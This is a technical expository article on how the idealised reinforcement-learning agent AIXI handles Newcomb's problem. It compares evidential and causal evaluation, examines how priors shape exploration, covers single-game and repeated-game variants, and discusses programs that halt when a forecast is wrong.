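# Whether a reinforcement-learning agent can learn that its own action is correlated with its environment without a causal model

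## The question, Newcomb's problem and the terms needed

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

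| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, the agent knows all of these facts, and the dispute is over what it should do given that knowledge. A reinforcement-learning agent starts out knowing none of them. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, using its own record of what it did and what followed. Suppose such an agent plays Newcomb's game many times without being told the rules, and the predictor never errs. Its record will list $1,000,000 for each round in which it took one box and $1,000 for each round in which it took both. The record won't include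 the predictor or the time when the box was filled, so it would be the same if a hidden mechanism filled the box after each choice.

Can an agent in this position learn that its environment is correlated with its action for some reason other than the action's effects? And can it use that knowledge to act well without being given a causal model?

### What the learner has to go on

At each time step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. In Newcomb's problem the action is one-boxing or two-boxing, the observation is what the agent sees in the opened boxes, and the reward is the money. The history is the sequence of past actions and percepts. *Exploration Potential* (2016) defines policies and environments as functions of the history. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. An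 environment ν(e | h, a) gives the probability of percept e after history h and action a. A policy and an environment together generate a probability distribution over entire histories.

The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. It usually does not know the environment's probabilities, so it cannot calculate the best policy (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Instead, it acts, receives a percept, adds both to its history, revises its estimates and acts again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes model-based from model-free agents. A model-based agent learns a model of the environment and plans inside it, while a model-free agent learns a policy directly or learns an intermediate quantity, such as the expected reward of each action. Both kinds have to balance exploration against collecting the rewards they already know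 how to get. An agent that always takes both boxes has no record of a round in which it took one, so it has no direct information about what one-boxing pays. Data gathered while following the current policy (on-policy data) always lack direct information about actions that the policy never takes.

A model-based agent also needs a set of hypotheses and a starting probability for each. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, uses computer programs as hypotheses and gives a program of l bits a weight of about 2 to the power minus l. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates it with two programs, one that prints zeros for ever and a longer one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Suppose the first takes 20 bits and the second 30, so the first starts with 1,024 times the weight of the second. Both programs predict the first ten zeros, so seeing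 them leaves the ratio unchanged, and an agent with only these two hypotheses expects an eleventh zero at odds of 1,024 to 1. If a one arrives instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, trace the idea to two old principles, keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the data and favouring the simpler ones. One well-known drawback is that program length depends on the programming language, and Neth notes that in some languages the program that switches to ones is the shorter of the two. Another is that no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so AIXI, the idealised agent that applies it to programs with actions as inputs and percepts as outputs, is a theoretical construction.

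### Correlation and explicit causal models

The Stanford entry uses a coin of unknown bias to separate evidence from influence. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, because it makes a bias towards heads more likely, but it has no effect on the next toss. Anyone who records pairs of tosses from many such coins will find that heads follows heads more often than it follows tails. This correlation is useful for predicting the next toss but not for making it land heads, because turning the coin heads-up by hand has no effect on that toss.

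An explicit causal model represents this difference with a graph and a rule for interventions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the standard definitions, which come from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and contains no loops. Each variable has a probability distribution conditional on its direct causes, and the product of these distributions is the joint probability of all the variables. To calculate the effect of forcing a variable to take a value, one removes that variable's own distribution from the product and substitutes the forced value wherever the variable appears as a cause. In the graph for the coin, arrows run from the bias to each toss. Turning the coin by hand removes the arrow from the bias to the first result, so the probability of heads on the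 next toss does not change.

A causal graph specifies the effects of interventions, which the observed probabilities alone do not determine. If a predictor is right 99% of the time and an agent has one-boxed in half of its rounds, the agent takes one box and finds it full in 49.5% of rounds, takes both and finds the opaque one empty in another 49.5%, and sees each of the two kinds of error in 0.5%. These frequencies fit a graph in which the agent's prior disposition causes both the prediction and the choice, but they also fit one in which the choice causes the contents. If someone forces the agent to take one box, the probability that it is full is 50% under the first graph and 99% under the second. Everitt and colleagues therefore stress that the intervention rule has a meaning only for a distribution that comes with a causal graph.

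An agent without an explicit causal model has only its history and the probabilities it can estimate from it, with no causal graph and no rule for interventions. Causal assumptions can still enter through the form of its hypotheses. The expression ν(e | h, a), for example, suggests that the action comes from outside and produces the percept. Everitt and colleagues call a model "dualistic" if the agent can influence its surroundings only through its actions and nothing else about the agent is available to those surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, compares the dualistic agent to someone playing a video game, where the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. This description fits chess well enough, but it doesn't fit a game in which the opponent has read the player's source code.

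### Two ways to score an action

The hidden state of the world at the time of choice is written s, and in Newcomb's problem it is the contents of the opaque box. Evidential evaluation scores an action a by the expected reward conditional on the agent taking it, so the probability of a percept e is the sum over hidden states of P(e | s, a) × P(s | a). Causal evaluation scores an action by what it would bring about, with everything it does not affect held fixed, so the probability of e is the sum over hidden states of P(e | s, a) × P(s). The formulas differ only in the last factor, because only evidential evaluation lets the action under consideration change the agent's belief about the hidden state.

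With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected value of one-boxing under evidential evaluation is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so evidential evaluation favours one-boxing. For causal evaluation, let q be the probability that the box is full, whatever the agent now does. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so causal evaluation favours two-boxing.

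The main argument for two-boxing is dominance: the million is either there or not, and in both cases the second box adds $1,000. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers fare better. Causal decision theorists accept that they do but reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the problem is unusual because it rewards irrationality. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% of 931 responses favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle but defend two-boxing on other grounds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) faults both camps, arguing that causal and evidential agents alike fail to capture the environment's causal structure accurately.

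The predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. At these stakes, the two evidential scores are equal when it is right 50.05% of the time, and any higher accuracy favours taking one box. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common because they require so little accuracy. Employers guess which employees are trustworthy, parents guess what their children intend, and a party with access to an AI system's source code could guess much better than either. The structure requires only that the action be evidence about some state it does not cause.

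### Four things an environment may depend on

The phrase "the environment depends on what the agent does" can describe at least four different arrangements. They differ in whether a learner can discover the dependence from its history and benefit from it.

In the ordinary case, the outcome depends on the action taken. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, among drivers who do not know which it has chosen. If accidents happen on the careful days, careful driving is the cause. When a predictor forecasts each individual choice with fixed accuracy, the average reward also depends on the action taken, although the causal explanation is different. One-boxing pays $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, however often the agent chooses each.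 Bell and colleagues note that this version fits an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

Now suppose that many cars of this type are on the road and other drivers know they are timid. Those drivers cut them off and refuse them right of way, so journeys take longer than the daily experiment would have suggested. The other drivers are responding to the policy, so today's action does not change their behaviour. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is a predictor that knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing but cannot foresee which action the agent will draw. It fills the box with probability p. Under any given policy, two-boxing then pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But the policy's average payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when the agent always takes one box.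 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar compromise for people, in which it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even if one-boxing itself is irrational.

A hidden cause can also link action and payoff with no predictor involved. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and has uncomfortable side effects. An agent handed a kitten would enjoy petting it, and petting does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it, so petting is evidence of infection. Under evidential evaluation the agent should leave the kitten alone, while under causal evaluation it should pet it. Many people who would take one box find the causal answer more sensible here, and Everitt and colleagues include the case to counter the impression that evidential evaluation is generally superior. Much depends on how the parasite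 affects the choice. It may create an inclination that the agent can notice and allow for, or it may bias whatever procedure the agent uses to decide, including a learned one.

Finally, the environment may contain a copy of the agent's own program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. If the players are copies with the same experiences, each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's, though neither choice causes the other. *Embedded Agency* asks whether one of two robots with the same source code and history should act as though its decision controlled both. Unlike a parasite, the copy learns, revising its estimates whenever the agent does. To predict the copy, the agent needs a hypothesis about a program as complicated as its own.

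## AIXI playing Newcomb's problem many times

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is the learner least likely to miss a dependence because it lacks the right hypothesis. Whether it learns to take one box in a long series of Newcomb games depends on when it sees the contents of the opaque box and on how its prior treats actions it has never tried.

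### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k of a life that ends at step n, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over eₖ … max over aₙ of Σ over eₙ of (rₖ + … + rₙ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₙ) = e₁…eₙ.

The formula is easier to read from the right. The letter q stands for an environment program, ℓ(q) for its length in bits, and U for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. The last sum is over the programs that print the percepts e₁…eₙ when given the actions a₁…aₙ. The actions and percepts before step k are the agent's real history, so the sum excludes any program that would have printed a different percept at any past step. AIXI learns by eliminating these programs, and the remaining programs keep their initial weights.

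These programs are deterministic, but as Hutter notes, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. A predictor that is right 99% of the time corresponds to programs that fill the box according to the action, except in a stored list of rounds where they do the opposite. For 1,000 rounds with ten errors, the list takes about 80 bits.

The bracket contains the future rewards. To its left, maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts, in the order the agent will act and observe. Each sum averages over what the surviving programs might print next, and each maximum assumes the agent will then choose its best action given what it has seen. A plan can therefore include trying an action and using the result to decide what to do next.

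Hutter described the formula as limit-computable, which means that a program could approach the right action through successive corrections without ever being able to confirm that it was right. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although agents that get arbitrarily close to its expected reward are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, the expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Scaled-down versions can run, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small form of poker without being given the rules. A series of Newcomb games is about the same size as the repeated games with two actions per player, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that Hutter says a brute-force approximation can handle.

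### When the opaque box opens after the choice

According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the model, AIXI assumes only that a computable distribution generates its environment. The model also restricts the order of inputs and outputs, which is called the chronological condition. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states it as a rule that the machine running the programs reads only the actions up to time t before it prints the percept for time t. A percept may therefore depend on actions already taken, but the probability of the percepts so far stays the same whatever the agent does next.

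In the standard game the agent acts first and then sees what was in the box, so the box's content is part of the percept that follows the action. The chronological condition therefore allows the content to depend on the action, even though the predictor filled the box an hour earlier, because the condition concerns only the order of entries in the history, and the filling of the box is not an entry. Even if the experimenter showed the agent a dated film of the predictor at work, a program could output a film consistent with the agent's action, provided that the agent watched it after choosing.

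The simplest programs for the game use one of four rules for the opaque box.

| Rule for the opaque box | Pay for one box | Pay for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full if the agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full if the agent takes both boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose AIXI had only these four rules, equally weighted, and played at least two rounds against a predictor that never errs. In the first round it takes both boxes, because two-boxing pays $501,000 on average and one-boxing $500,000, and either choice will eliminate two rules. It receives $1,000, which leaves "always empty" and "full if the agent takes one box". In the second round it takes one box, because compared with two-boxing it would lose $1,000 under the first of these rules but gain $999,000 under the second. It finds the million, which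 rules out "always empty", so it takes one box in every later round.

AIXI learns the correlation between its action and the box's content without representing the predictor. It could hardly represent one, since a program that predicted AIXI would have to compute AIXI's actions, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that these are harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses. AIXI only needs a program that outputs the right percepts for each sequence of actions, and a very short program does this. The same program fits the percepts whatever mechanism produces them, so AIXI does not learn why the correlation holds. It is disputed whether AIXI would still rely on such a program in a single game, knowing from wider experience that the box was filled beforehand.

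Regularity in the agent's choices can make it harder to tell whether the box's content depends on its action. If the choices alternated, the rule "full in every even round" might fit as well as the rule that the content follows the action, and only a break in the pattern would distinguish them. A program that ignores the action has to contain a schedule of contents that matches the agent's choices. When the choices have no pattern, the schedule takes about one bit per round, so after 30 such rounds the program has about a billionth of the weight it would have without the schedule.

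This is the ordinary Markov decision process that Bell and colleagues had in mind. It has only one state, so it is a multi-armed bandit, which Leike calls the simplest reinforcement-learning problem. In a bandit problem, a player chooses among slot machines, each with fixed but unknown odds. A far simpler learner than AIXI will do close to the best possible in the long run if it takes the action with the best average so far, but picks at random with probability 1/t in round t. Bell and colleagues regard the predictor that knows only the agent's probabilities as more realistic for AI, since a program can randomise while its source code reveals the probabilities.

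### Actions the agent has not tried

The four-rule example gave the rules equal weights. Under a Solomonoff prior, their weights depend on their lengths, and a program that ignores the action may well be shorter than one that uses it. Suppose AIXI has taken both boxes in every round and received $1,000 each time. "Always empty" and "content follows the action" both predicted all of these percepts, so their relative odds are the same as before the first round, and more rounds of two-boxing would not change them.

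Whether AIXI then tries one box depends on the odds and on the number of rounds left, m. Assume that it counts all rounds equally. Taking both boxes throughout pays $1,000 × m under either rule. The alternative is to take one box now and continue according to the result. If the box is always empty, the agent gets nothing this time and goes back to two-boxing, so the trial has cost it $1,000. If the content follows the action, the agent gets $1,000,000 in each of the m rounds, a gain of $999,000 × m. Let p be the probability that the content follows the action and q the probability that the box is always empty. The trial pays if

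p × $999,000 × m > q × $1,000, or p/q > 1/(999m).

A rule that is b bits longer than its rival has 2^(−b) times the rival's weight. The trial is therefore worthwhile as long as b is below the base-2 logarithm of 999m, which is just under 10 bits for m = 1 and about 16.6 bits for m = 100. Doubling the number of rounds raises this limit by one bit.

If the handicap is exactly 10 bits, the odds are 1 to 1,024. With one round left, one-boxing is worth about $976 and two-boxing $1,000, so AIXI takes both boxes. With two rounds left, AIXI would still take both boxes if it had to fix both choices in advance, because two-boxing twice is worth $2,000, while one-boxing twice is worth about $1,951 and one-boxing followed by two-boxing about $1,976. But the alternation in AIXI's formula lets it take one box first and base its second choice on the result, which is worth about $2,950.

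If AIXI considers only these two rules, it makes the trial in the first round or never. While it takes both boxes, the odds don't change, and fewer rounds remain in which it could benefit from a discovery. Under geometric discounting, which multiplies each round's reward by a further factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) replaces m in the inequality, so an agent with γ = 0.99 always decides as if it had 100 rounds left. It still makes the same decision each time, because neither side of the inequality changes.

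A one-boxing habit is vulnerable in a similar way. After a long run of one-boxing, the rule that the content follows the action competes with rules under which the box is now full whatever the agent does. If one of those other rules is true, the agent is giving up $1,000 a round. Trying both boxes costs $999,000 if the content follows the action and gains $1,000 in each of the m remaining rounds if it does not. At even odds, the trial is worthwhile only if more than 999 rounds remain. These stakes make AIXI quick to test one-boxing and slow to test two-boxing, which favours the better habit, but this asymmetry would disappear with other amounts in the boxes.

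The size of the handicap depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why this matters more for AIXI than for passive prediction. When a Solomonoff predictor faces a computable sequence, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors, because the predictor keeps receiving data that correct it. No such bound holds for AIXI, because its prior also determines which data it collects. If a change of language made the hypothesis "content follows the action" 20 bits longer than its rival, AIXI would not try taking one box unless at least 1,050 rounds remained, so in a shorter series it would never learn whether the hypothesis was true.

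### Priors that prevent the trial

Leike proves that if the prior gives positive weight to the true environment (a "grain of truth"), the agent's estimate of the future rewards from any policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. An AIXI that always takes both boxes will thus come to forecast $1,000 a round, which is correct. The theorem does not cover its forecast for one-boxing, which may stay wrong forever. Leike also argues that a Bayesian agent explores when its prior makes exploration worthwhile, but that in large classes of environments this leaves some actions untested.

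The prior can make the agent expect to lose a great deal by departing from a policy. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to any chosen computable policy. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and start from an ordinary universal prior. They then add an environment that matches this prior's predictions as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure, an outcome they call hell. The added environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and the ordinary prior gets ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number. While the agent obeys, both parts predict the same percepts, so these weights never change. A departure is worth 0 if the agent is in the added environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent will therefore obey as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

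Suppose the chosen policy is to take both boxes every time. If $1,001,000 counts as a reward of 1, then $1,000 counts as about 0.001. With ε = 0.0005, an AIXI that expects two-boxing to keep paying $1,000 a round never tries one box, however long it lives. A failed trial costs $1,000 once if the box is always empty, but $1,000 in every remaining round if one-boxing leads to hell. In the second case, m appears on both sides of the inequality for the trial and cancels, so the odds have to exceed 1 to 999 however many rounds remain.

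Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Every program on their modified computer begins with a string of bits, one for each step. A 1 swaps the two actions at that step before the rest of the program reads them. All strings are equally likely. In the Newcomb series, each program that rewards one-boxing in a given round therefore has a counterpart of equal weight that rewards two-boxing in the same way, and observations from earlier rounds favour neither. As a result, AIXI is indifferent between all policies throughout its lifetime.

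Both priors are artificial, as Leike and Hutter concede for the indifference prior, whose shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. Other results also support the general conclusion. Leike and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proofs that in some computable environments AIXI does not approach the best achievable reward, even in the long run. They add that nobody can affirm that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem, the class that includes the Newcomb series, without further assumptions about the universal computer. Hutter had counted it in AIXI's favour that no other agent does at least as well in all environments and better in some, but Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, including always two-boxing.

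An AIXI with a reasonable prior might still stop taking both boxes. Trying only one box costs $1,000 and may bring in $999,000 a round, so only a strongly biased prior would prevent the trial. But AIXI has no mechanism that would force the trial if it has such a prior.

Leike discusses two agents that do explore. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. At odds of 1 to 1,024, it will act on "content follows the action" in about one draw in 1,025. Two-boxing doesn't change the odds, so this chance stays the same at every draw until the agent tries one-boxing. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that gradually falls to zero. One round of one-boxing would show which of the two rules is true, and at these odds the expected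 gain is about 0.011 bits. This amount does not shrink while the agent takes both boxes, so the threshold must eventually fall below it. Leike proves that the expected reward of Thompson sampling approaches the best achievable from the agent's current situation. That reward may be low, because the agent would enter hell by exploring if one-boxing really led there.

### When both boxes are transparent

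Now suppose the box with the million is transparent too. The agent sees whether the box is full, then chooses, and then receives its money. The predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. The content is now a percept that comes before the action, so under the chronological condition it may depend on the history up to that moment but not on the coming action. "Full if the agent is about to take one box" no longer describes an environment program, because the machine would have to print the content before reading the action that determines it. AIXI gives this rule zero weight, and no evidence can raise it.

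Within a single round, AIXI reasons like a causal decision theorist. Once it has learned how the boxes pay, every program that fits those payments gives it $1,000 more for taking both, whether the box in front of it is full or empty. This is the dominance argument, and AIXI reaches it without a causal graph because its hypotheses must produce the box's content before the action. If the choice does not affect later payoffs and the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees averages $11,000 a round and one that always leaves the $1,000 averages $990,000, the same as with an opaque box.

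The record may even contain a perfect match, with one-boxing after every full box and two-boxing after every empty one. Environment programs do not have to explain this match, because they receive the actions as inputs and never predict them. They only have to account for the sequence of contents, given the earlier actions. Unlike AIXI, a learner that predicted its own actions together with its percepts could represent the match directly.

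The chronological condition does let earlier actions affect any later percept, so AIXI can give weight to a program in which the box is full if the agent took one box in the previous round. Under such a program, leaving the $1,000 costs the agent $1,000 now but puts $1,000,000 in the next box, so AIXI will leave it in every round but the last. In a series of ten rounds that begins with a full box, it expects nine payments of $1,000,000 and a final one of $1,001,000, a total of $10,001,000.

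A real predictor would pay this agent less. It foresees that AIXI will leave the $1,000 in the first nine rounds and take both boxes in the tenth, so it puts $1,000,000 in the other box in every round but the last. AIXI collects $9,001,000, while an agent that was certain to leave the $1,000 in all ten rounds would collect $10,000,000. AIXI does as well as that agent for nine rounds, even though it mistakenly explains the contents of the box by its reputation. Nothing in its history corrects this mistake, because reputation and prediction give the same contents as long as the agent's choice stays the same.

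Reputation and prediction have different effects when the agent changes its choice. If an agent that has been taking one box switches to both, a reputation leaves the present box full and empties the next one, while a predictor has already emptied the present one. With an opaque box, AIXI has a program for each possibility, and a single switch is enough to decide between them. In the four-rule example, the million that AIXI found in the second round, right after a round of two-boxing, would also have eliminated the rule that the box depends on the previous choice. With a transparent box, the switch refutes the reputation program, but AIXI has no program for prediction to replace it, because such a program would have to work out AIXI's next choice from the history, which is not computable. AIXI can only use rules such as "the tenth box is always empty". After several series of ten rounds,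 that rule would fit everything AIXI had seen, and it would keep taking both boxes in the tenth round, where a firm disposition to leave the $1,000 would have brought the million.

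## AIXI when its own play supplies no evidence

In the repeated game, AIXI needs only one round of one-boxing to find out that the content of the opaque box depends on its action. But AIXI may meet the predictor only once, with only other players' games as evidence. Or it may deal with a party that responds to how its program is written, which its actions cannot change.

### One game after watching a thousand

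In a 2014 online debate about what AIXI would do in a single game of Newcomb's problem, a member of the two-boxing camp proposed a test. AIXI first watches the predictor play against 1,000 other agents. Each time, it sees the predictor prepare the box and then sees the player choose, and the prediction turns out to be right. AIXI's own boxes stay closed in front of it throughout. Then AIXI plays once. The test is meant to give AIXI the information a human player has in the standard problem, including good evidence that the box's contents are already fixed.

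The two-boxing camp sorted the programs AIXI might use into three classes. The box is full in the first class and empty in the second, and in the third its content depends on the action input. Only the third class can make AIXI take one box, and the camp considered it needlessly complex. The predictor forecasts the other 1,000 players from what they are like, so a program of the third class needs a special clause that bases the forecast for AIXI alone on the action itself. The program also has to hide that action from AIXI until AIXI has chosen. The camp argued that the more AIXI learns about ordinary physics, the more complexity such a clause adds compared with a program that treats AIXI like everything else. AIXI therefore takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this by the same argument, and AIXI leaves with $1,000.

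The other camp replied that every environment program already receives AIXI's actions as input. They pictured this input as a tape that is complete before the program starts, so the program can use any part of it at any point. The program could use the tape to set the initial state of a simulated world, and both the forecast and the choice would follow from that state. A world in which AIXI takes one box would have a different past from a world in which it takes both, so nothing would need to travel back in time. One participant estimated that this would add fewer than 100 bits to the program's length, and thought AIXI's camera could supply that much evidence in a fraction of a second.

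The chronological condition rules out the simplest version of this idea, because what AIXI sees before its choice cannot come from an initial state that depends on that choice. But another program from the same debate obeys the condition. It runs two versions of the simulated world from the moment the predictor prepares the box, one with the box full and one with it empty. When the action arrives, the program drops the version in which the forecast was wrong. This works as long as both versions look the same to AIXI until it chooses, which an opaque lid does not always ensure. If the predictor has to fetch the million from a safe in AIXI's view, the versions differ before AIXI chooses, so the two-boxing camp was right that hiding the action has a drawback.

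As in the last round of the repeated game, AIXI takes one box if the third class has more than 1/1,000 of the total weight, which allows the class a handicap of just under ten bits. A handicap of 100 bits would leave the class with about one part in 10^30 of the weight, unless the evidence made up the difference.

The 1,000 games are evidence that the other players' choices are linked to the contents of their boxes, but not that AIXI's choice is linked to the contents of its own. If the players' choices have no pattern, a program that stores the choices and the contents separately needs about 2,000 bits for them, while one that derives the contents from the choices needs about 1,000 bits and a short rule. Both camps accepted that AIXI would find the link. But a program can apply this rule to the other players and still have an empty box for AIXI, and it saves the same 1,000 bits. Data change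 the relative weights of two programs only if the programs predicted the data differently. The camera's pictures don't help either, since programs of all three classes can predict them equally well.

The comparison therefore depends on the programs' lengths, which depend on how much AIXI has seen. Suppose its record of the other games is only a table, with each row giving a player's choice and the box's content. A short program might copy the choice into the content column in every row, including the last, where it reads AIXI's choice from the action input. A program that leaves AIXI's box empty has to make an exception for that last row. The two programs could easily differ in length by only a few bits, in which case AIXI would take one box.

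Now suppose AIXI has seen enough to simulate the players and the predictor in physical detail. The players' brains or source codes determine both their choices and the predictor's forecasts, so the simulation reproduces 1,000 correct forecasts without a rule that content matches choice. It produces a forecast for AIXI in the same way, from earlier events. For the content to follow AIXI's action, the action would have to enter the simulation at a second place, besides the robot arm that picks up the boxes. If there are a billion candidate places, specifying the right one takes about 30 bits, so a simulation with this addition gets about a billionth of the weight of the simulation without it. A single mistake by the predictor would further favor the simulation without it, because the short rule that content matches choice would need about ten bits to record which of the 1,000 games was the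 exception, while a good enough simulation would reproduce the mistake without any addition.

The two-boxing camp has the better case if AIXI knows a lot of physics, and the one-boxing camp has the better case if it knows little more than the results. Neither camp has a proof, because choosing a different programming language could shift the comparison by more than ten bits.

Some one-boxers argued from the terms of the problem that if AIXI has enough evidence that it is playing Newcomb's game, it must give most of its weight to programs in which the box's content matches its next decision. (One of them took the programs to print actions as well as percepts, which would make AIXI a different agent.) Their opponents answered that "the box is empty" also meets this requirement if AIXI is going to take both boxes. AIXI expects an empty box, takes both boxes and finds it empty, so it is right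 about everything that happens. It also expects that one-boxing would have paid nothing, which is correct under causal evaluation but not under evidential evaluation. Playing the game this way gives AIXI no evidence to distinguish "the box is empty" from "the content follows the action", because both predict $1,000 for two-boxing.

It makes little difference that a computable predictor cannot run AIXI. One participant imagined a predictor that simulates the agent for a limited time and fills the box only if the simulation finishes and shows it taking one box. AIXI can work out that the simulation will run out of time, so it expects an empty box and takes both. Another pointed out that a cleverer predictor could reason about AIXI without simulating it. If AIXI is sure that its action does not affect the box's contents, it takes both boxes whatever it expects to find, so the predictor leaves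 the box empty.

One defender of one-boxing eventually changed the example so that AIXI lives in a house and plays many times, wanting the million on some days and fearing burglars on others. AIXI would then see the box's contents change with its choices, but this is the repeated game again.

### Programs that stop when the forecast is wrong

The one-boxing camp also proposed programs in which the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Such a program simulates the forecast, sets the box's contents and waits for the action. If the action differs from the forecast, the program loops forever and prints nothing more.

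AIXI can consider a program like this, though an opponent doubted it. In Wyeth and Hutter's account of AIXI's hypotheses, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), interaction can end after a finite number of steps, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. They explain that AIXI cannot leave such hypotheses out because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will at some point fail to produce a prediction.

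When AIXI evaluates an action, its formula counts a program only through the percepts it prints. A program that prints none drops out of the sum, and the formula does not scale up the weights of the remaining programs, so the missing weight contributes no reward. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing weight as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward values every policy as if this probability led to a state with reward 0 for ever.

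*Value Under Ignorance* gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends without a reward. With a discount of one half per step, always taking the first action has a value of 1, and always taking the second has a value of 2/3.

In a single Newcomb game, the stopping programs have the following values.

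| Program | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Box full, stops if the agent takes both | $1,000,000 | $0 (no percept) |
| Box empty, stops if the agent takes one | $0 (no percept) | $1,000 |

AIXI considers two ordinary programs and two stopping programs. With equal weight on the stopping programs alone, one-boxing would be worth $500,000 and two-boxing $500. Of all four programs, one-boxing earns more only under "full, stops if the agent takes both", where it earns $1,000,000 more. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more under each of the other three. AIXI therefore takes one box if "full, stops if the agent takes both" has more than 1/1,001 of the total weight.

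The camp member who suggested the stopping clause expected it to add only a small, constant number of bits, which a constant amount of evidence could offset. If a full box and an empty box are otherwise equally likely, the clause must add fewer than nine bits. If AIXI's other evidence makes an empty box 100 times as likely as a full one, the limit is about three bits. AIXI can't gather evidence for the clause before it plays, because any program that would have stopped in an earlier game has already been ruled out, and the rest printed the same percepts they would have printed without the clause.

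The clause also has side effects. Suppose AIXI expects a further $10,000,000 after the game. It would lose that money too if its action proved the forecast wrong, so "full, stops if the agent takes both" now favours one-boxing by $11,000,000, and "empty, stops if the agent takes one" favours two-boxing by $10,001,000. If these programs have enough weight to matter, AIXI will tend to do whatever it thinks the predictor forecast. If it has followed the two-boxing camp's argument and so expects an empty box, it has one more reason to take both.

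The direction of the effect depends on the reward scale. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would normally leave an agent's choices unchanged. If $2,000,000 is subtracted from every payoff in the single game, two-boxing still pays $1,000 more under the ordinary programs. But the program with the full box now gives −$1,000,000 for one box and 0 for both boxes, and the program with the empty box gives 0 for one box and −$1,999,000 for both. Each stopping program now gives the higher payoff to the action that proves the forecast wrong. AIXI would prefer that action because it avoids a loss, regardless of how reliable the predictor is.

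The missing probability can be assigned a value other than zero. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they think it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. They prove that the Choquet integral, one way of averaging under such ignorance, gives AIXI's usual values when the agent maximises its sum of rewards. With the original payoffs, AIXI therefore makes the same choice under this interpretation.

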